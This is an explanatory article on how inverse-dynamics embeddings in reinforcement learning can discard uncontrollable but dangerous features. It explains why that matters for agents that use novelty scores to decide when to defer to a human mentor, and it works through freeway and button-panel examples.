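# Inverse-dynamics embeddings and the uncontrollable hazards they can hide

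## Embeddings, novelty scores and asking for help

An inverse-dynamics embedding is a compressed description of what a machine observes. A neural network learns to produce it by predicting, from two consecutive observations, which action the machine took between them. Researchers in reinforcement learning use such embeddings because they tend to keep whatever the machine can influence and drop the rest, such as flickering screens, leaves in the wind or passing traffic. Dropping the rest helps as long as it is harmless, but may do damage if the machine also relies on the embedding to detect when something unusual is happening and it should ask a person for help.

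### Agents and what they observe

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for making sequences of decisions. In the standard setup, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent interacts with an environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as turning the steering wheel. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The reward is a number that measures how good an action is in a given situation, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards.

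Camera images are hard to work with directly because they contain thousands of numbers, most of which hardly matter. An encoder is a network that turns an observation, or a short run of them, into a much shorter list of numbers called an embedding. The encoder in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) turned four greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels (7,056 numbers) into 288 numbers.

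Compressing observations into an embedding discards some information. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a self-driving car to illustrate which information to leave out. The colour of the buildings and the kind of trees along the road are irrelevant to steering, but the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the pedestrians are essential. Too much information in the embedding slows learning, and too little makes the best policy unattainable. Aliasing occurs when an encoder gives two different observations the same embedding, so no component that works only from the embedding can tell them apart.

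The survey's measure of an embedding is how well it supports learning a policy for some set of tasks. If the embedding is also used to raise an alarm, it must register things that never came up while the agent was learning the task.

### Novelty and the decision to defer

A deployed agent will meet situations that were not in its training, no matter how long it trained, and learned policies often behave unpredictably in such situations. One precaution is to give the agent a mentor, which is a person or trusted system that can advise it or take over. Examples include a backup driver in an autonomous car and a doctor who oversees a surgical robot. The agent defers when it stops to ask the mentor, or hands over control, instead of acting alone.

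The agent then needs a way to decide when to defer. A common choice is a novelty score, which measures how far an observation's embedding lies from the embeddings seen in training. In the simplest version, the system stores the training embeddings and measures the distance from the new observation's embedding to the nearest stored one. The agent defers if this distance exceeds a threshold, usually written ε, and carries on otherwise.

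Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, build an algorithm and a proof around this rule. At each step, the agent works out what a default learning algorithm would do. It searches its record of earlier requests for situations in which the mentor chose that action, and measures the distance from the current situation to the closest one. If the distance is greater than ε, the agent asks for help, copies the mentor's action and adds the case to its record. Otherwise, it takes the default action. At first the record is empty, so the distance counts as infinite and the agent always asks.

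A smaller ε gives a stronger safety guarantee, but the agent may have to ask for help more often. In the theorem, the bound on how far the agent can fall short of the mentor at avoiding catastrophe shrinks in proportion to ε. The bound on the number of requests contains a term that grows as 1/εⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions of the space in which the agent measures distance. Halving ε therefore halves the first bound and multiplies that term by 2ⁿ, which is 1,024 for ten dimensions.

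All of this depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor's action was right in one situation, reusing it in another lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two. A "situation" can be any encoding of the agent's circumstances, so the assumption is a condition on the encoder. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk did jump at 3 mm, a suitable encoding would have to place the two far apart. The guarantee therefore holds only if situations that differ in dangerous ways are far apart in the embedding.

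An agent could avoid the problem by asking for help at every step, but that would take up a lot of the mentor's time. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), Danesh, Trinh and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the agent's score for every step the expert controls. At the highest penalty, an agent that hands over the entire task scores about zero on average. They compared 23 ways of learning when to hand over across 19 simulated environments, and no method was best in all of them. An agent can also decide when to ask based on its own uncertainty rather than a distance. In *When to ASK* (2026), Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. When the uncertainty exceeds a set threshold, the agent consults a small language model. On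 FrozenLake, a toy navigation game, this brought no improvement on familiar tasks, but the combined system reached a reward of 0.95 on transfer tasks.

A threshold rule can fail in two ways. In a false alarm, the agent defers when it doesn't need to. In a missed hazard, harm is possible and the agent should act differently, but the score stays below the threshold, so the agent drives on.

Designers can measure the false-alarm rate in advance because this requires only familiar data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a procedure that scores every training example against the rest, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold so that a chosen fraction lies above it. With 10,000 examples and a chosen rate of 5%, the threshold is the 9,500th score. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022)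 typically let 95% of familiar data pass, and they count it as an advantage that setting the threshold requires no unfamiliar examples. But the same procedure can't estimate the missed-hazard rate, because that would require examples of hazards. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a camera that delivers ten images a second would set off an alarm every two seconds on average, so designers who want a usable car will raise the threshold, which lets more hazards through.

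How much a given threshold misses depends heavily on the embedding. Sun and colleagues tested their score on networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, using pictures from other collections as the unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold at 95%, an average of 29.15% of these foreign pictures passed as familiar when the embedding came from an ordinary classifier. The figure fell to 11.07% when the same architecture was trained with an objective that draws pictures of the same class together. Sun and colleagues call these errors false positives, but they are misses in the terms used here. Foreign pictures are not hazards, so the percentages do not carry over to cars, but the dependence on the embedding should.

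In extreme cases, an embedding can omit what matters entirely. Something like this seems to have happened in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which studied agents in CoinRun, a platform game in which the goal is a coin. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the triggers based on the agent's internal state activated only after mistakes had occurred. On further investigation, that state appeared not to represent the coin at all.

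### The noisy television

Compression can lose the hazard. Measuring novelty on the raw pixels would avoid this, but hardly anyone does so because of the noisy-television problem.

The problem comes from research on curiosity. When the task reward is rare, such as a single point at the end of a maze, researchers often encourage exploration by adding an intrinsic reward for observations that are new to the agent or that it predicts badly. If the maze contains a television showing static, the agent can collect this intrinsic reward forever by standing in front of the screen, because the random pixels never repeat or become predictable. Pathak and colleagues take this example from Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early theorist of artificial curiosity, and add their own example of tree leaves moving in a breeze. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021)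 traces the problem to Schmidhuber's papers of 1991.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe the confusion in terms of two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks with experience, while aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world that experience can't remove. Static is entirely aleatoric, so a novelty score that can't separate the two will stay high no matter how much static the agent sees.

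Experiments support this. Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of an agent's view of a three-dimensional maze with white noise. An agent with pixel-based curiosity, which had solved the maze without the noise, did far worse, while an agent whose curiosity used an inverse-dynamics embedding kept a perfect score. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some runs eventually reached the goal consistently. The inverse-dynamics embedding no longer protected the agent once it could control the channel.

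Later remedies also have gaps. Random network distillation scores the current image instead of predicting the next one. It copes with a television that flips among a few pictures, but *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that an infinite series of new pictures could still trap the agent forever. Hou and colleagues, who offer their own remedy, describe robust exploration near noisy televisions as an open problem.

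An agent that asks for help in novel situations isn't drawn to television static, but static still makes a novelty score computed from pixels unreliable. Suppose 40% of the pixels in a 42 by 42 greyscale frame, about 706, are static, each with a random value between 0 and 1. If nothing else changes, the squared distance between two such frames averages 706/6, or about 118, with a standard deviation of only about 5. Every frame is therefore roughly 10.8 from every other frame, and storing more frames barely reduces the distance to the nearest one.

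If the designer set the threshold on footage without a television, every frame with static exceeds it, and the agent calls its mentor constantly. If the footage did include static, the threshold falls among the large distances that static produces. A hazard that turns five pixels from black to white then adds 5 to a squared distance of 118, which is about as much as the ordinary scatter, so the agent doesn't call for help over small changes such as a distant object on a collision course.

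### A car on a divided freeway

In a footnote to *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) give the example of a divided freeway, where a barrier separates cars travelling in opposite directions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress an observation into an embedding and to rebuild the observation from it. To rebuild an image of the freeway, it has to encode the cars beyond the barrier too, so each arrangement of those cars gets its own embedding.

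The traffic beyond the barrier is a distractor, meaning that the agent's actions don't affect it and that it matters neither to the agent's task nor to anyone's safety. If the far carriageway had only twenty places where a car might or might not be, there would be over a million possible arrangements of traffic. Lamb and colleagues raise the case because modelling those cars is wasted effort for an agent that can never interact with them. The traffic also causes trouble for an agent that asks for help when it sees something novel. Much like static, it keeps producing new arrangements, none of which requires help, so the novelty threshold has to rise until they stop setting off alarms.

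An embedding that left out the far carriageway would fix this. The novelty score would be the same whether that side had a traffic jam, a convoy of lorries or an empty road, so the threshold could stay low enough to catch a stalled car or a flooded lane on the agent's own side. Inverse-dynamics embeddings are attractive for this reason, since predicting the agent's own steering and braking would seem to require no knowledge of the cars across the barrier.

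Then one of those cars crosses the barrier and comes the wrong way down the agent's carriageway. The image barely changes, because the car has the same shape and colour and is only a few metres further to one side. The agent still can't control where the car goes, but the car now threatens everyone's safety, and the agent should brake, change lanes or hand over to its mentor while there is time.

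Early papers on these embeddings differ on such a case. Pathak and colleagues say that a good embedding should represent things that can affect the agent even though it cannot control them, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. Burda and colleagues warn that embeddings learned by predicting actions may fail to represent important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. Can an embedding leave out the harmless traffic and still represent the wrong-way car?

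## What counts as controllable, exogenous and hazardous

The agent on the freeway can't control the cars beyond the barrier or the wrong-way car, but only the wrong-way car should change how the agent drives. Whether a feature of the world matters is therefore a separate question from whether the agent can change it. Researchers also use the word "exogenous" in different ways, so a patch of ice can be exogenous in one paper and endogenous in another.

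### Control and relevance

*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) treats controllability and relevance as independent properties. A feature is controllable if its next value depends on the agent's action, and exogenous if it changes independently of that action. A feature is relevant if it determines the reward, and therefore the best action, and irrelevant if it has no effect on the reward.

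This gives four combinations. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with a person opening a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible. *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses a person driving a car.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | The curtain; the car's speed, position and direction | A bird that the moving curtain scares away; the music in the car |
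| **Uncontrollable** | The weather outside; the surrounding vehicles | A distant plane; remote scenery |

Distractors include planes and scenery, while uncontrollable hazards include weather and surrounding vehicles. Pendharkar's experiment concerns features that are uncontrollable but relevant. According to Pendharkar, earlier researchers had identified the loss of such features as a risk but had not measured it in isolation.

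The table simplifies relevance, because a feature can affect the reward without affecting the best action. For example, more sunshine means more light in the room, but the person should open the curtain whatever the weather. Wang, Du and colleagues conclude that the best action depends only on features that are both controllable and relevant, so the agent can treat everything else as noise.

Their conclusion holds under two conditions. The uncontrollable feature must evolve on its own, without influencing anything the agent controls, and it must affect the reward only by adding to it. Wind fails the first condition for a sailor because it moves the boat. A traffic light fails the second. Suppose a driver gets 1 point for crossing on green, loses 100 for crossing on red and gets 0 for waiting. If the light merely added to the reward, it would add the same amount whether the driver crossed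 or waited, and the best action would never change. (The curtain doesn't quite fit either, since the weather adds no light while the curtain is closed, but opening it is never worse.)

Liu and colleagues reject the conclusion. They argue that a policy needs every feature that directly or indirectly influences the reward, whether or not the agent controls it. They are surely right about driving, where a person has to slow down in fog. But Wang, Du and colleagues discard an uncontrollable feature only if it meets their conditions, and a hazard that calls for a different action never meets them. The dispute is therefore largely about how often uncontrollable features meet those conditions in practice.

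Designers still disagree about which features to keep. Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, sort features into the same four groups and predict the reward from both relevant groups, including the uncontrollable one. *CF-JEPA* (2026) learns without reward data, so it can separate features only by whether they are controllable, and it uses only the controllable part to choose actions. The paper states that this works for background pixels and noise but can't capture things that directly interfere with the task, such as something blocking the view.

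Relevance also depends on what the reward covers. If a designer rewards a car only for arriving quickly, an injured person at the roadside is irrelevant by definition. Hazards must therefore be defined by possible harm, whether or not the reward includes that harm. An uncontrollable hazard is an exogenous feature that signals possible harm and so should change what the agent does, including whether it defers to its mentor.

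### Things that can affect the agent

Pathak and colleagues draw the line without mentioning reward. They divide everything that can change the agent's observations into three groups:

- things that the agent can control
- things that it can't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by another agent
- things that it can't control and that don't affect it, such as moving leaves

They think a good embedding should omit only things that make no difference to the agent, such as the moving leaves.

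This is what they want from an embedding, but the paper is less consistent about what training produces. According to the abstract, the method ignores whatever cannot affect the agent, so the embedding would still include the other vehicle. Later, they write that the embedding has no incentive to encode features that the agent's actions don't influence, which would mean omitting the vehicle.

"Affect the agent" is also ambiguous. If the agent is a car, another vehicle can affect it by hitting it, but an injured stranger at the roadside doesn't affect it. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) has a similar three-way division, but its middle group contains features that influence the reward even though the agent's actions don't influence them. The stranger belongs in that group if the reward depends on what happens to people outside the car.

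### The Ex-BMDP

The definitions so far concern one feature at a time. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, instead define a whole environment, which they call an Exogenous Block Markov Decision Process, or Ex-BMDP. Its hidden state has an endogenous part, s, and an exogenous part, written with the Greek letter ξ. If the agent takes action a, the probability of the next state (marked with primes) is:

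T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T(ξ′ | ξ)

The factor T(s′ | s, a) makes the next endogenous state depend on the current one and the action, but not on ξ. The factor T(ξ′ | ξ) makes the exogenous part evolve independently of both the endogenous state and the action. The two parts are also independent at the start. The agent sees neither part directly, but each observation determines both, because no two hidden states produce the same observation.

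In one example, an agent walks along a path beside a pond. The agent's position is the endogenous state, while the ducks, the people in the background, the swaying trees and the changing light are exogenous. The ducks' movements are correlated from one image to the next, so the agent can't average them away as it could camera noise. The model allows any number of exogenous states but only finitely many endogenous ones, and researchers have proved guarantees for action prediction in this setting.

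Independence has to hold in both directions. Lamb and colleagues, who use the same model, apply "exogenous" only to aspects of the world that can never interact with the agent. An obstacle that blocks a robot arm is endogenous even if the arm can't move it, because it changes what the arm's actions do. The endogenous state therefore contains more than the controllable features.

The endogenous state s must also contain the causes of whatever is in it. If ice changes how a car responds to steering, the ice belongs in s. The temperature determines whether the ice melts, so it must be in s too, or the next endogenous state would depend on something in the exogenous state ξ. Clouds also belong in s if they affect the temperature of the road, although Efroni and colleagues give clouds as an example of an exogenous process in navigation. The equation allows a designer to put the entire world into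 s and leave ξ empty, so Lamb and colleagues look for the smallest endogenous state that contains everything needed for control.

The equation does not restrict the reward. In an Ex-BMDP, the reward is a function of the observation and the action, and the observation also reveals the exogenous state. Efroni and colleagues say in their introduction, however, that the exogenous state does not affect the agent's task. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) defines a related model in which exogenous factors do not affect the reward. A designer who uses that model and penalizes harm to bystanders has to include the bystanders in the endogenous state, even if they never interact with the agent.

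### A looser definition

The definition in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) is older and weaker. In the same symbols, it reads:

T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, ξ, a) · T(ξ′ | ξ)

The only change is the ξ in the factor for the next endogenous state. The agent still can't influence the exogenous features, but they can influence the agent and the things it controls. One of the paper's examples is a mobile phone network whose controller tries to minimize the number of users with poor bandwidth. It can't control how many customers there are, where they go, or the atmospheric conditions that change the capacity of each wireless channel.

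Exogenous features can also influence the reward in two ways. Dietterich and colleagues split the reward into a sum:

r = r_exo(ξ) + r_end(s, ξ, a)

The term r_exo depends only on the exogenous features, so the agent's actions cannot change it. The term r_end depends jointly on the endogenous state, the exogenous features and the action. The long-run value of a state provably splits in the same way. No policy can change the exogenous part of that value, so an agent that maximizes r_end alone also maximizes the full reward.

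Dropping the exogenous reward, r_exo, can speed up learning because it removes variation that the agent can't control. Under the bound on the number of trials, this helps whenever the total return varies more than the endogenous return alone. It doesn't help if the endogenous and exogenous returns offset each other strongly enough.

This procedure removes a reward term but leaves ξ in the problem. If a car were trained this way, its reward would no longer count delays that a storm causes to everyone, but the car would still need information about where the storm had left ice.

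Unless otherwise noted, a feature is exogenous if its evolution does not depend on the agent's actions, as in the definitions of Pendharkar and of Dietterich and colleagues.

### Four hazards on the freeway

Suppose that the agent's only actions are steering, accelerating and braking, and that none of them changes any of the following:

- **Ice** lies across the agent's lane and changes what steering does now.
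- **A wrong-way car** is 400 metres away. It doesn't affect the agent's car yet but may collide with it.
- **An injured person** lies on the shoulder, clear of the traffic, and will never affect the car's motion. The agent ought to stop.
- **A cracked pier** supports a railway bridge beside the freeway. The bridge can't fall on the road, and no way of driving helps, but the mentor can have the trains stopped.

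The table shows where each definition places them.

| Hazard | Control and relevance | Three-way division | Ex-BMDP | Looser definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | Uncontrollable, relevant | Can affect the agent | Endogenous | Exogenous; influences the car's motion |
| Wrong-way car | Uncontrollable, relevant | Can affect the agent | Endogenous, if the model includes the impact | Exogenous; influences the car's motion on impact |
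| Injured person | Uncontrollable; relevant if the reward counts the person | Doesn't affect the agent | Exogenous | Exogenous; influences the reward for stopping |
| Cracked pier | Uncontrollable; affects the reward at most, not the best way to drive | Doesn't affect the agent | Exogenous | Exogenous; adds the same loss however the car drives |

All four are exogenous under the looser definition, but only the person and the pier are clearly exogenous in an Ex-BMDP. A proof that an embedding discards everything exogenous in an Ex-BMDP therefore gives no reason to worry that it discards ice. The same claim would be alarming under the looser definition, because it would mean the embedding discards ice too.

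The wrong-way car is harder to classify because its label depends on how a designer models a crash. *VIGOR-MPC* (Trisovic, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for racing cars and distinguishes two kinds of information about the surroundings. Some, such as the curvature of the track, enters the equations of motion. The rest, such as an obstacle, has no direct effect on the motion but limits where the car may go. Ice would enter the equations of motion, whereas a distant car would only mark a region to avoid.

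In a simulator where a collision throws both cars across the road, the other car's position helps determine where the agent's car goes next, so it has to be endogenous in an Ex-BMDP. If the simulator only subtracts points for a collision and lets the cars pass through each other, the other car never influences the agent's motion and can be exogenous, even though the real danger is the same in both cases.

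Liu and colleagues class surrounding vehicles as uncontrollable because the agent's last action has no direct effect on them, but they point out that other drivers respond when a car cuts in. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature controllable if the action influences it at any later time, so a driver who swerves in response to the agent's braking would be controllable. A feature is action-relevant if the agent can't control it but it influences something controllable, and action-irrelevant if the agent can't control it and it influences nothing controllable. Their system drops only the action-irrelevant features.

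They estimate these influences from data. Roughly, one feature influences another if knowing its current value improves the prediction of the other's next value, given the action and all the remaining features. If no car crossed the barrier during training, the traffic on the far side never improves the prediction of the agent's own motion, and the test classifies it as action-irrelevant. The traffic then looks exogenous in the data, although it is endogenous by the standard of Lamb and colleagues because it could have interacted with the agent.

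More data of this kind wouldn't help in the case of the injured person. Wang, Xiao and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a robot that can open two doors. An obstacle that may block a door is action-relevant, but a clock on the wall influences nothing the robot controls, so the system drops it. They acknowledge that the robot then can't learn to open a door only when the clock shows 1 pm, but they assume that such tasks are relatively uncommon. They make this assumption because a reward can depend on any feature, so an embedding that served every possible task could omit nothing. But "stop if someone is hurt" has the same form as "open the door at 1 pm", and a car can't follow that rule if its embedding omits the injured person.

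This placement assumes that stopping doesn't change the person's condition. If a passenger could get out and give first aid, the agent's braking would affect the injury some steps later, and the person would be controllable in the scheme of Wang, Xiao and colleagues.

Whether the danger from the cracked pier is exogenous depends on which actions the agent can take. If the agent can only drive, the expected loss from the bridge is the same whatever it does. Dietterich and colleagues would put that loss in r_exo, which the agent can ignore without driving any worse. If the agent can also defer, it can alert the mentor, who can stop the trains. The loss then depends on what the agent does, so the danger to the trains is no longer exogenous under either equation. An encoder trained only on steering, accelerating and braking has no examples of deferring in its data.

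### Control over exposure

An agent can often control its exposure to a hazard without controlling the hazard. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the ice is 200 metres ahead. One second later, the ice is 170 metres away if the car holds its speed, or 173 metres away if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Braking changes the car's distance from the ice but not the ice's position on a map, so the distance is controllable and the position is exogenous.

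A camera on the car records something more like an object's distance than its map position, since nearer objects look larger. Whether "the ice" is controllable depends on whether the phrase refers to the ice's map position or its distance from the car. Similarly, the agent's braking affects the gap between its car and the wrong-way car, but not the wrong-way car's position on the road.

The injured person and the cracked pier don't threaten the agent, so it has no exposure to reduce. Other people bear the risk, and keeping the agent's car further away doesn't protect them. The agent can reduce its exposure to the wrong-way car, but it has little time. If the other car is also travelling at 30 metres per second, a gap of 400 metres closes in under seven seconds.

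## What predicting the last action keeps and drops

When a driver turns the wheel, the next camera image shifts in a way that reveals the direction of the turn. Action prediction trains an encoder on this kind of evidence. A short calculation shows why the encoder can drop information about the traffic beyond the barrier, and which hazards it can drop as well.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

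In 2017, Pathak and colleagues built a curiosity agent that learned its embedding this way. Its Intrinsic Curiosity Module has three networks. The encoder φ turns an observation x into an embedding φ(x). The inverse model takes the embeddings of two consecutive observations, φ(x) and φ(x′), and outputs a probability for each possible action. The forward model takes φ(x) and the action a, and predicts the next embedding.

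Training lowers the inverse loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the inverse model gave to the action the agent really took:

L_inv = −log p̂(a | φ(x), φ(x′))

In the maze, the agent had four actions: move forward, move left, move right and do nothing. An inverse model that gives each action a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits. If it gives the action the agent took a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.15 bits. The error signal passes back through the inverse model into the encoder, which changes in whatever way makes the action easier to predict.

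The forward loss is half the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one:

L_fwd = ½ ‖φ̂(x′) − φ(x′)‖²

The curiosity reward is this squared distance times a constant. The agent therefore gets the most reward where it predicts the consequences of its actions badly, but only consequences that show up in the embedding count. According to *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026), the forward loss in this design trains only the forward model, so only action prediction trains the encoder.

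### Why the far traffic cancels

The best possible inverse model would output the true probability of each action given the two observations. Bayes' rule gives this probability in terms of the policy π(a | x), which is how often the agent picks action a after seeing x, and p(x′ | x, a), which is how likely the next observation is after that action:

p(a | x, x′) = π(a | x) · p(x′ | x, a) / Σ_b π(b | x) · p(x′ | x, b)

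The denominator sums over all actions b, so it is the same for every action a. The probability of action a is therefore proportional to π(a | x) · p(x′ | x, a).

In an Ex-BMDP, the likelihood of the next observation splits into three factors:

p(x′ | x, a) = q(x′ | s′, ξ′) · T(s′ | s, a) · T(ξ′ | ξ)

Here q is the probability that the hidden state produces this particular observation. Only T(s′ | s, a) contains the action. The factors q and T(ξ′ | ξ) appear in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so they cancel. If the policy is also exogenous-free, π(a | x) equals π(a | s), and the result is:

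p(a | x, x′) = π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, b)

The exogenous state ξ has disappeared.

Suppose a car steers left half the time and holds its course the other half. Steering left puts it in the left lane with probability 0.9, and holding course puts it there with probability 0.2. If the car ends up in the left lane, the probability that it steered left is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. Now suppose a lorry also appears beyond the barrier, which happens 1% of the time whatever the car does. Both terms shrink by a factor of 100, so the probability becomes 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.0010), which is still about 82%.

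Efroni et al. and Lamb et al. prove versions of this result, and *Agent-Controller Representations* (2022) proves it for two observations any number of steps apart. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026), which studies how to infer actions from video without action labels, still makes both assumptions, an Ex-BMDP and an exogenous-free policy. The cancellation fails if the policy reacts to ξ, because π(a | x) then depends on ξ.

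Lamb and colleagues add the condition that the pair of observations has a positive probability of occurring, because otherwise the probability of the action is undefined. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how the inverse model or the encoder responds to a new hazard, such as the first car to cross the barrier if none did in training.

The cancellation also fails under the looser definition of exogenous features, where the next endogenous state depends on ξ. The factor T(s′ | s, ξ, a) then contains both the action and ξ, so ξ stays in the formula. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) writes w for uncontrollable features that affect how the controllable ones change, and e for those that don't. The paper uses this division to analyse a different training objective, which rewards an agent for having control over its future. In action prediction with an exogenous-free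 policy, only e cancels of the two.

Ice is an example of w. Suppose a small turn of the wheel on a dry road changes the car's heading by 5 degrees, and a large turn on ice does the same. A model can't predict which turn the driver made from the change in heading unless the embedding also contains the ice.

Pathak and colleagues wanted their embedding to include vehicles driven by other people. By this calculation, such a vehicle helps to predict the agent's action only when it changes what that action does, as in a collision. The wrong-way car 400 metres away doesn't yet change what steering or braking does, so it doesn't help predict the action.

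### When a feature helps

The same reasoning gives a test for any feature of the world, without assuming an Ex-BMDP. Let A be the action and H the hazard as it appears in the two observations. Let S and S′ be everything else that the embeddings contain before and after the action. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The conditional mutual information is the amount by which H reduces the uncertainty about the action:

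I(A; H | S, S′) = entropy of A given S and S′ − entropy of A given S, S′ and H

This number is never negative. For the logarithmic loss above, it equals the most that including H in the embedding can lower the average loss. The formula doesn't include reward or harm, so if the number is zero, encoding H can't improve the prediction, however dangerous H is.

A positive value may still be too small to matter in training. If a hazard helps predict the action in one transition out of 10,000, and saves one bit each time, encoding it lowers the average loss by 0.0001 bits. A network with limited capacity or training time could easily miss that gain. Even a large value may not be enough when actions are continuous and the loss is the squared error, as in Ivashkov and colleagues' system, because a feature that shows only how widely the actions vary, and not their average, doesn't reduce the squared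 error.

As a one-bit example of the test, suppose a robot faces a panel with two buttons and a lamp. The lamp shows a hazard bit c, which is 0 or 1 at random and changes independently of the robot. The robot flips a fair coin to choose button 0 or button 1. If the button's number equals c, the panel burns the robot.

First, suppose the next image shows whether there is a burn mark but not which button the robot pressed. The burn mark alone leaves the two buttons equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, because either could have matched the lamp. Knowing c as well reduces the uncertainty to 0. For example, if the lamp shows 1 and there is a burn, the robot pressed button 1. An encoder that minimizes the loss therefore keeps c.

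If the burn leaves no visible mark, the next image contains no evidence about the action. Uncertainty about the action is 1 bit with or without c, so c doesn't help predict it, even though the lamp matters as much to the robot's safety as before.

The lamp also adds nothing to the prediction if the image shows the robot's arm over the button it pressed, because the arm's position already shows which action the robot took. This is true even if the burn mark is visible.

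| What the next image shows | Uncertainty without c | Uncertainty with c | Does c help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The burn mark only | 1 bit | 0 bits | Yes |
| Neither the burn mark nor the button | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |
| The button, with or without the burn mark | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |

Pendharkar tested a bit of this kind. The reward depended on whether the action matched the bit, but the next image didn't show the result. Using an embedding trained on random actions, a simple classifier predicted the bit with 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

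On a road, cases like the arm over the button are probably the most common. How a car steered can usually be inferred from its motion, so a feature that determines only whether the manoeuvre was safe adds little to predicting the steering. Ice is different because it changes how the car moves.

### Useless features can survive

Pathak and colleagues write that the embedding has no incentive to encode uncontrollable features, which is a weaker claim than saying that training removes them. The calculation above describes the best prediction of the action, and many embeddings allow that prediction. Even an encoder that copied the whole image would allow it, because the inverse model could ignore the irrelevant parts. Efroni and colleagues are careful to write that such a representation "can ignore" information that doesn't help to predict the action.

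Identifying one of four actions takes 2 bits, but the Intrinsic Curiosity Module's embedding had 288 numbers, which left plenty of room for features that don't help predict the action. Even before training, an encoder with random weights produces outputs that vary with much of the image. Training on the inverse loss strengthens the features that help predict the action, but the loss does not penalize the rest.

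To remove a feature reliably, a designer needs either a bottleneck, such as a limit on how many different embeddings the encoder can produce, or a second loss that penalizes useless features. Without either, the embedding could happen to retain the lamp in the one-bit example, but it could also retain television static. A designer who relies on the embedding to exclude static or represent a hazard would have to check both.

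### Early tests in games

In the 2017 test, the agent had to navigate a maze in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game *Doom*, and received a reward only when it found a vest about 270 steps away. The agent with an inverse-dynamics embedding kept its perfect score when white noise covered 40% of the view, which is evidence that the embedding dropped at least some useless features.

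The noise was unrelated to the agent's actions, so it fails the information test. If much of it had reached the embedding, the forward model's errors would have stayed high everywhere, and the curiosity reward would have done little to distinguish new rooms from familiar ones. The agent's success suggests that this didn't happen, though the score is only indirect evidence about the embedding. Because the noise was a pure distractor, the experiment can't show what happens to a feature that is uncontrollable but dangerous.

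In the same paper, an agent trained only on curiosity crossed more than 30% of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and learned to kill or dodge enemies without any reward for doing so. It could have learned this even if the inverse-dynamics embedding didn't represent the enemies. The network that chose the actions had its own encoder, as Ivashkov and colleagues point out, and the embedding served only to compute the reward. Pathak and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to avoid enemies because dying kept it in a small part of the game, where its curiosity reward soon ran out. That explanation doesn't require the enemies to be in the embedding either.

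A year later, Burda and colleagues compared embeddings across 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Their agents learned from curiosity alone, without a score or any signal that a game had ended. The researchers wanted an embedding to be compact, stable during training, and sufficient, meaning that it contains all the important information. They rated inverse-dynamics embeddings as compact but not stable, and gave them a "Maybe" for sufficiency. Raw pixels and a type of autoencoder got a "Yes" for sufficiency.

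The "Maybe" reflects the paper's warning that the embedding may leave out important things the agent can't immediately affect. Agents with inverse-dynamics curiosity outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, but this doesn't show whether the warning is right, because a high score doesn't show that the embedding included every danger.

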